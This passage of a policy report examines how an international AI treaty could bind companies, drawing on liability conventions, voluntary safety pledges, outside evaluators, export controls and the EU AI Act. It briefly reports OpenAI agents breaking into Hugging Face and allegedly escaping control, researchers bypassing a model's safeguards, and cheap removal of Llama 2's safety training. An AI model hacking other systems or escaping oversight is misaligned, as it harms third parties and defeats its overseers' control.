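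A vaccine maker that wants samples of viruses with pandemic potential must sign a standard contract with the WHO. It chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. The contract provides for binding arbitration. Companies that use the network supplying the samples also together pay a separate $28 million a year.

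The framework is only a resolution, so it does not bind member states as a treaty would, but the contracts do bind the companies. An international body can therefore put binding duties on private firms without a new treaty or national law, provided that it has something they want. No flu pandemic tested the promises in the framework's first decade, and a government could still forbid a factory on its territory to export vaccine.

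The contracts cover physical samples, but a laboratory can now rebuild a flu virus from its genetic sequence, which scientists often publish. The 2011 contract does not clearly cover a company that uses the sequence and never asks for the sample. WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens and sequences to a later annex. Similarly, a contract that a developer signed to get model weights would not bind anyone who downloaded them elsewhere.

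### Who pays for an oil spill

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Two years later states agreed on a convention that makes the ship's registered owner pay for pollution damage without proof of fault. A 1992 version raised the limits on the owner's liability, and an amendment took the limit for the largest ships to about $120 million at recent exchange rates. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly. They sue in the country that suffered the damage, and courts in other member states must recognise the judgment.

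A companion convention requires any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year to contribute to an international fund, which covers losses above the shipowner's limit. The shipowner and the fund together can pay up to about $275 million, and some countries have joined a further fund.

In Vázquez's terms, the tanker owner's liability is indirect because national courts apply it, as they do an airline's liability under the Warsaw Convention. But the treaty specifies who pays, how much, and under what standard of liability, so governments have little left to decide. Member states must also require proof of insurance from every tanker that uses their ports, wherever it is registered. The United States has not joined and has its own oil pollution law, but an American tanker still needs an insurance certificate to unload in Rotterdam.

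Nuclear liability conventions work similarly. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims can claim only against the operator, so a company that supplied a faulty part normally owes them nothing.

The conventions have not covered the largest accidents. Spanish courts put the damage from the tanker *Prestige*, which sank off Galicia in 2002, at about €1.5 billion, while the oil conventions capped compensation at €172 million. The Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear convention before Chernobyl, and it paid other countries nothing. The insurance rule also has gaps. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers with doubtful insurance have carried Russian oil, mostly to buyers whose governments do little checking.

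### Two attempts that stalled

African governments tried to put companies before an international criminal court. In June 2014, the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol to add a criminal chamber to a planned African court. The chamber would be able to try companies for 14 crimes, including corruption, dumping hazardous waste and illegal exploitation of natural resources. Prosecutors could prove a company's intent from its policies, and its knowledge from information divided among its staff. The rule on knowledge would suit cases against AI developers, where one team may test a model's abilities and another may decide to release it.

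The protocol needs 15 ratifications, and ten years after its adoption only Angola had ratified it. It lost the support of many human rights groups because it protects serving heads of state from prosecution. Governments may also have worried that a court that can try a mining company can uncover which officials the company paid.

In 2003, experts on a UN human rights sub-commission approved draft "Norms" for multinational companies. The International Organisation of Employers objected that states, not private persons, have human rights obligations. The Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt the Norms in 2004. Vázquez thought the Norms went well beyond existing law and that some would have been hard to apply. For example, a duty to provide the best attainable health care does not specify how much of its profit a company must spend.

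Ecuador and South Africa revived the idea in 2014, when the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. A 2017 outline included duties for companies, but the drafts since 2018 have placed the duties on states. Campaigners want the direct duties back. Stop Corporate Impunity's *Arguments for Establishing Proper and Direct Obligations for* (2022) argues that such duties would let judges hold companies responsible under the treaty itself. Many rich countries, where most multinationals are based, have shown little interest in the project. Neither this attempt nor the earlier one had an established court, a resource or a market to make companies comply.

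### What an AI treaty could use

| Regime | What keeps companies in line | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | A shared court and control of nuclear material | Move the plant outside the EU |
| Seabed contracts | The right to mine | Get a permit from a country outside the convention |
| WHO flu contracts | Virus samples | Rebuild the virus from its sequence |
| Oil spill conventions | Entry to ports | Trade where nobody checks the insurance |

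An AI treaty is unlikely to have a shared court like Euratom's, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Arbitration is more realistic. Both countries belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts in more than 170 states enforce arbitration awards. An AI treaty body could sign a contract with each developer that specified what the developer would owe for breaking it.

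Suppose refusing inspectors cost $5 million a day and a developer refused for 30 days. The arbitrators could award $150 million, and the treaty body could then ask a court to seize assets in any of those countries. A judge may refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy, and an American judge might do so if the government claimed that the inspection threatened national security. The treaty body could still collect in other countries where the company had assets.

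The treaty body would also need to give developers a reason to sign. It has nothing like uranium or virus samples to offer, since developers make their own models and buy or rent their own chips. Governments could provide a reason by selling advanced chips only to companies with a contract. As with Belfield's plan, this could bring in developers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but probably not those in California unless the US government cooperated.

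Access to customers is the best lever for countries that have no frontier developer. Suppose the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and India agreed that nobody could sell access there to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without a contract with the treaty body and, say, $2 billion of insurance. Trager and colleagues propose a similar scheme, but theirs requires the developer's home country to have a certificate, so American companies would depend on Washington. Under a rule like the one for tankers, OpenAI could comply by itself.

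Australia could then have sued OpenAI or its insurer in an Australian court for the cost of the Medicare portal investigation, without proving fault or blaming the United States. The treaty would have to define damage broadly enough to include such costs, and it would also have to cover agents that a company runs only internally. OpenAI would accept this only as a condition of selling its products in Australia and the other member countries.

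This approach does not work on published weights, and it would have little effect on a Chinese company with few foreign customers. The larger risk is political, because the Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules burden American firms. A single country could easily back down. A group of countries with several hundred million paying customers would have a better chance of resisting, especially if developers preferred one contract to different rules in each country.

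### Would direct duties let governments off?

Business groups and some lawyers fear that direct duties on companies would weaken the duties of states. In 2003 the head of the United States Council for International Business complained that the UN Norms would make companies responsible for carrying out treaties that governments had negotiated. In a lawsuit over Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam, the American law professor Kenneth Anderson argued that direct duties fragment responsibility and let states "morally off the hook". Vázquez replies that governments would welcome such duties if this were true, and their reaction to the Norms suggests that they do not.

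A treaty can also impose duties on both states and companies. *Corporate Obligations under International Law* (2004), a paper from a conference of international lawyers in Berlin, points out that the drafters of the Norms wanted companies' duties to supplement those of states. Euratom works this way. Officials from the state of Lower Saxony visited the Lingen plant on 29 May 1990, two months before the Commission imposed its sanction, and ordered ANF to tighten its security. The Commission's decision also left ANF's responsibility under national law unchanged.

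The objection is stronger when a treaty caps liability. Under the oil conventions, victims can rarely recover more than the cap from the shipowner, and the conventions give them no claim against the state that registered a dangerous ship. If an AI treaty capped a developer's liability at $2 billion and didn't mention the developer's government, that government could argue that the treaty had settled the whole question of compensation. The drafters could prevent this with a clause that preserves the state's duty of due diligence and requires it to pay for some of the damage above the cap if it supervised the developer badly.

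Duties placed directly on companies are also a poor substitute for state duties in military work. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material being processed for defence needs, and governments would surely demand a similar exception for AI. If a developer trained a model for its country's armed forces, its contract with the treaty body would probably not apply, and only a promise by the government could limit the work.

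## What are agreements signed by the companies themselves worth?

Frontier developers have made many promises without a treaty. They signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, a European code of practice in 2025 and an accord at the White House in 2026, and the largest have written safety policies of their own. None of these documents is a treaty under international law, and most are not contracts either. The companies have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep and have narrowed or dropped some of the more demanding ones. Their signatures have had consequences when a law, a regulator or a buyer relied on them.

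### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. The 20 include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, G42 and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, though they joined a similar Chinese pledge that December.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep its risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". One commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* called that wording "quite soft".

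METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 published frameworks in 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. The eight signatories without a framework included Mistral, IBM, Samsung and all three Chinese companies. They faced no penalty because the commitments don't include any.

Companies made similar commitments to President Biden in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The scores used only public evidence, so a company that had good security but didn't disclose it would have scored badly.

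### How long a pledge to pause lasted

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more capable models if it could not meet its own safety standards for them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead.

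That was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, but by 2026 a pause would have hurt the company far more. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control, but nobody could sue Anthropic over that.

California's SB 53 already applied by then. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can weaken that framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Anthropic could therefore drop the pledge lawfully if it met those conditions.

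### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If a pause by one company is pointless, the leading developers could all slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but they object to rivals agreeing to do so because subscribers would get less for their money.

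The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a concern for safety is not a general defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

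The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Messages of support for an essay contain no date, no compute limit and no means of verification, so the suit could easily fail on this point. A more precise deal would be easier to challenge in court. Antitrust law gives rivals a reason to keep any joint promise vague, but a slowdown needs exact terms that each company can check.

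Amodei had anticipated the problem and, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A Justice Department letter promising not to sue would be too weak, because private plaintiffs could still go to court. Congress has allowed stronger protection in emergencies. In 2020, for example, officials used the Defense Production Act to shield companies that coordinated medical equipment supplies. But an American exemption would not protect companies from EU competition rules.

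Companies may also jointly ask for regulation, and the subscribers do not object to that, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If a treaty capped training compute and each state party put the cap into its own law, the companies would be obeying a legal limit and would not need an agreement with one another.

### The White House Accord

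President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the four layers of control in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

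1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses the same controls independently.
4. **A committee of independent board members.** It oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

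The companies promised to do this "regardless of whether this is required", according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times reports. It names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise further antitrust concerns. Companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing on when to train them.

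Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, although OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from Microsoft and Amazon. No Chinese or European developer signed.

The accord does not settle whether its steps should become law "over time", but parts of it may become law anyway. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, contains many of the same ideas, and that California passed laws in October to create a validation process for AI auditors.

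### Did the outside evaluators get in?

In his September essay Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies have since announced arrangements, Anthropic after 33 days and OpenAI after 65.

Anthropic gave a team from METR access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Apollo's come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

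| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; the team must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
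| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and the team needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |

Anthropic says it has done what it promised, while OpenAI has done part of it. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't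 look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's promise. The accord requires only an assessment by an independent outsider and doesn't specify what the outsider may see. The signed accord was therefore easier to satisfy than the unsigned promise Altman had made two weeks earlier.

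The programme is still an improvement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site. Apollo's team has four months and is allowed to say publicly what it could not examine. Anthropic compares its own scheme with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot make them leave.

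### Should companies have a seat at the table?

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, makes the best-known case for letting companies take part in summits and even sign agreements alongside governments. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that a few technology companies control AI so completely that they already have some of the power of states, and that governments know less about AI than the companies do. They accepted that including the companies would give them more influence, but thought that rules made without the companies would fail.

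Critics gained a good example of the risk in August 2026, when the White House spoke to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies about its voluntary scheme for reviewing new models but kept the rules private. Smaller developers objected (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September, a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress could not properly write a law without seeing it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

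Companies can contribute expertise to a treaty without deciding its rules. Chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only governments signed it. The International Labour Organization goes further by giving employers a vote. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote on new labour conventions, though only states can ratify them. An AI treaty body could similarly give developers votes on technical standards, balanced by independent scientists and the public.

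### When somebody relies on the signature

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show the European Commission that they meet their legal duties on serious risks under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

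Meta still has to obey the act and show by other means that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. The code also makes vague duties specific. For example, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it. Refusing to sign the code makes compliance with the act harder to prove, whereas refusing to sign the Seoul commitments had no consequences.

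Agreements signed by companies can also work across borders. Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, an American company can voluntarily certify that it will follow a set of privacy rules in order to receive personal data from Europe. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks this commitment, because American law forbids deceptive business practices. The US government could let AI developers commit to a treaty's reporting rules in the same way, without a new law on AI. It would need to offer them something in return, as the privacy framework does, and the commission would have to be willing to enforce their commitments.

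Buyers can make a promise binding too. After a building that housed clothing factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a safety agreement with two international trade unions. The agreement let the unions take a company to arbitration, and one company paid $2.3 million to settle a case. Factories that refused repairs lost their orders from every company that had signed. Banks, hospitals and governments that buy AI services could likewise require developers to accept outside evaluators, and to go to arbitration if they shut those evaluators out.

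Even an unsigned assurance can become evidence in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

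A law against deception can only be used against companies that have made claims. If California wins, a cautious lawyer might advise other developers to promise less, because a company that had never described its testing would be harder to sue for deception. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

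## What happens when a company works across several countries?

California could sue OpenAI because the company is based there. Most governments have less control over any frontier developer. They may host one of its data centres, supply part of its hardware, or have only some of its customers. Several governments already use their power over one part of a company's business to control the rest of it.

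### One training run, several governments

Suppose an AI treaty requires each state party to license training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to let inspectors check them. A developer registered in state A wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It rents a data centre in state B, with chips that a company in state C designed, and it will sell access to the model worldwide. The run would need about 87,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days.

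| Step | Who can act, and why | If that state is outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go to the data centre | C, because the designer is its national and its export law covers the chips | The chips arrive without conditions, unless the state that manufactures them sets some |
| The developer plans the run | A, by nationality, and by territory over staff who work there | The developer needs no licence at home, and B has to control the run alone |
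| The run takes place | B, by territory; it can inspect the building or cut the power | Inspectors cannot enter, but A can forbid the run or demand the records |
| Customers use the model | Any state with customers, by territory or effects | People there can buy access to an unlicensed model |
| The developer publishes the weights | A and B, before publication | If A stays out, the developer can publish from home without permission |

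If only B stays out of the treaty, A can require the developer to log the training, and inspectors can check the log at the company's offices. But the log would come from a building the inspectors cannot enter, so A would do better to forbid its companies to train large models in non-member states.

A's absence does more damage because, even if B refuses the run, the developer can take it to another country, much as The Metals Company turned to Washington for its mining permit. If only C stays out, A and B can still license and inspect the run, though they lose the best record of who bought the chips.

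The developer could also set up a subsidiary in B and have it train the model. A's law would then have to cover any company that a parent in A controls.

For many frontier models, A, B and C are all the United States. If the United States stayed out of a treaty, the other members would have little influence over those models except through customers in their own countries.

### Chips that stay under American rules

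The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore stays under American rules when a Malaysian company resells it. The United States bases its jurisdiction over the chip on where the technology came from, which doesn't fit neatly under either territory or nationality.

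Until November 2026, a company based in China could rent an advanced chip in a third country even though, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains, it needed a licence to buy the same chip anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

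On 16 November, BIS released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one site or to several linked ones.

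That is the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 chips would take a year to perform just under 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore affects customers far smaller than a frontier developer. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so a Chinese company that rented such a cluster abroad would be well over the limit.

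BIS avoided the old question about remote access by attaching the licence to the chip. If a data centre already has the chips and later takes on such a customer, its owner needs American permission. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

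The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the other five countries, American-owned buyers are exempt if they report their purchases.

In the hypothetical, C would thus have a say over data centres in B without asking B, but it would still need B's help with inspections. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting where countries tolerate evasion.

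Nobody can yet judge the new rule, but smugglers got around the older controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The US government has also loosened its controls on direct sales. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The government takes a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and buyers must keep banned users from accessing the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

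### The letter that switched off two models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, to a few partners for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

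Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use either of two Anthropic models, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

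Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That was too little time to build nationality checks, so everyone lost access. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days.

The legal basis was thin. Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement. Lutnick also treated remote access as an export, despite BIS's earlier advice.

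Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful that access to a model counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, so it is hard to argue that the company has released its technology. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers, a method called distillation. But American rules let companies share compiled programs with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

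No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and work with officials on future releases, and reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In July, the head of BIS told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global (2026)).

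A company's home state has a lot of control over a model the company runs on its own servers. One letter cut off customers in every country, including countries whose governments had no complaint. A treaty could use the same power to enforce the suspension of a licence.

The letter did much less about the danger Lutnick had in mind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including ones with published weights, could find them too (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

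### What the EU can demand from a foreign developer

The European Union has few frontier developers of its own, so it relies on access to its market to influence them. Its AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Some duties concern training that took place elsewhere. For example, a developer that trained its model in Texas still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

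Before selling a model in the EU, a foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the European Commission's AI Office. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the office why. The EU therefore has a contact on its own territory, though the fines for breaking the rules on models fall on the developer.

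Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and test models itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the rules.

European data protection law has a longer record against foreign firms, and the results depend on what the company stands to lose. When Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access within about four weeks. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company without an EU office, has resisted more than €90 million in fines from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. The EU can probably make OpenAI or Google comply with the AI Act, but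 it has much less power over a developer with no European customers.

The act also does little about a model that never reaches the market. If the developer in the hypothetical used its model only inside state A, the Commission would usually have no product to withdraw.

### How shipping and the ozone treaty closed escape routes

A shipowner can register a ship in a country with lax rules, and on the high seas only that country can normally enforce rules on board. But the ship has to enter ports, and a port state has jurisdiction over ships in its territory. In 1982, nearly four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany, 14 European governments agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors check foreign ships against the international safety and pollution conventions and detain dangerous ones until the owner repairs them. Repeated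 detentions can get a ship banned from all ports in the region.

The governments also promised to give ships from countries outside a convention "no more favourable treatment". A shipowner therefore gains little in European ports by registering a ship in a country that has not joined.

Inspectors detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and about 3% in 2010. The rate has since been nearer 4%, but inspectors began concentrating on risky ships in 2011, so the later figures are not directly comparable. The inspections seem to have made ships that visit Europe safer. But the worst ships can still trade elsewhere, as many of the tankers carrying Russian oil do.

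If members of an AI treaty set similar terms for companies selling to their customers, testers could examine what a model does, as an inspector examines a hull. They could not learn from the model how well the company guards its weights, and could at best estimate how much compute it used. Members would have to require access to evidence on both as a condition of sale.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed a similar risk, that factories making ozone-depleting chemicals would move to countries outside the treaty. From 1990, Article 4 banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, it also banned exports of the chemicals to those countries and imports from them of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

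Every UN member has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of the chemicals it controls compared with 1990. The trade bans probably helped. South Korea had been expanding its own production but joined in 1992, partly because its exporters feared losing their markets. But in 1990 rich countries agreed to pay for poorer ones to convert their factories, and China and India joined after that. DuPont and other manufacturers also had substitutes to sell. Because all this happened within a few years, it is hard to tell how much the bans contributed.

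Membership did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and a year later they traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China.

The protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because such products carry no reliable trace of how they were made. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods made with uncertified AI would face the same problem.

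### When the developer publishes the weights

In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had claimed to the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores that week, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model, and American companies were soon running R1 on their own servers.

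American export law is also weakest once a model's weights are public. It exempts software that has already spread widely, as Harvard Law Review notes. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered only closed model weights, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later could not have recalled them.

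The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper. It exempts some open models from needing an authorised representative, but normally not those above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model, but this would only stop the developer from distributing it.

People who modify a published model are even harder to regulate. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the hypothetical, that threshold would be 10^26 FLOP. Yet in 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

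A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips. Two ordinary servers hold 16 of these chips, far fewer than the 750 at which the American rule on data centres applies. Running thousands of copies at once would require many more chips, so cloud companies could still notice the largest users.

A treaty would therefore have to control the decision to publish the weights. State A should require approval no matter where the developer stores its copies, because an employee can upload the weights from anywhere. Testers evaluating the model for approval would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. If State A is outside the treaty and the developer publishes, the members can only limit the harm, for instance by fixing the software that the model is good at attacking.

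Countries without frontier developers have good reasons to resist a rule that restricts publishing model weights. Published weights let their researchers study a model and their companies use it without depending on a foreign supplier. After 12 June 2026, a company in Germany or India could reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker model on its own servers to a better one that an American official could switch off in an evening. These countries would accept a treaty restricting publication more easily if it also protected their access to hosted models.

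### The risk of retaliation

China objected to the November chip rule within a day. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, and said the rule went against understandings between the two presidents (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

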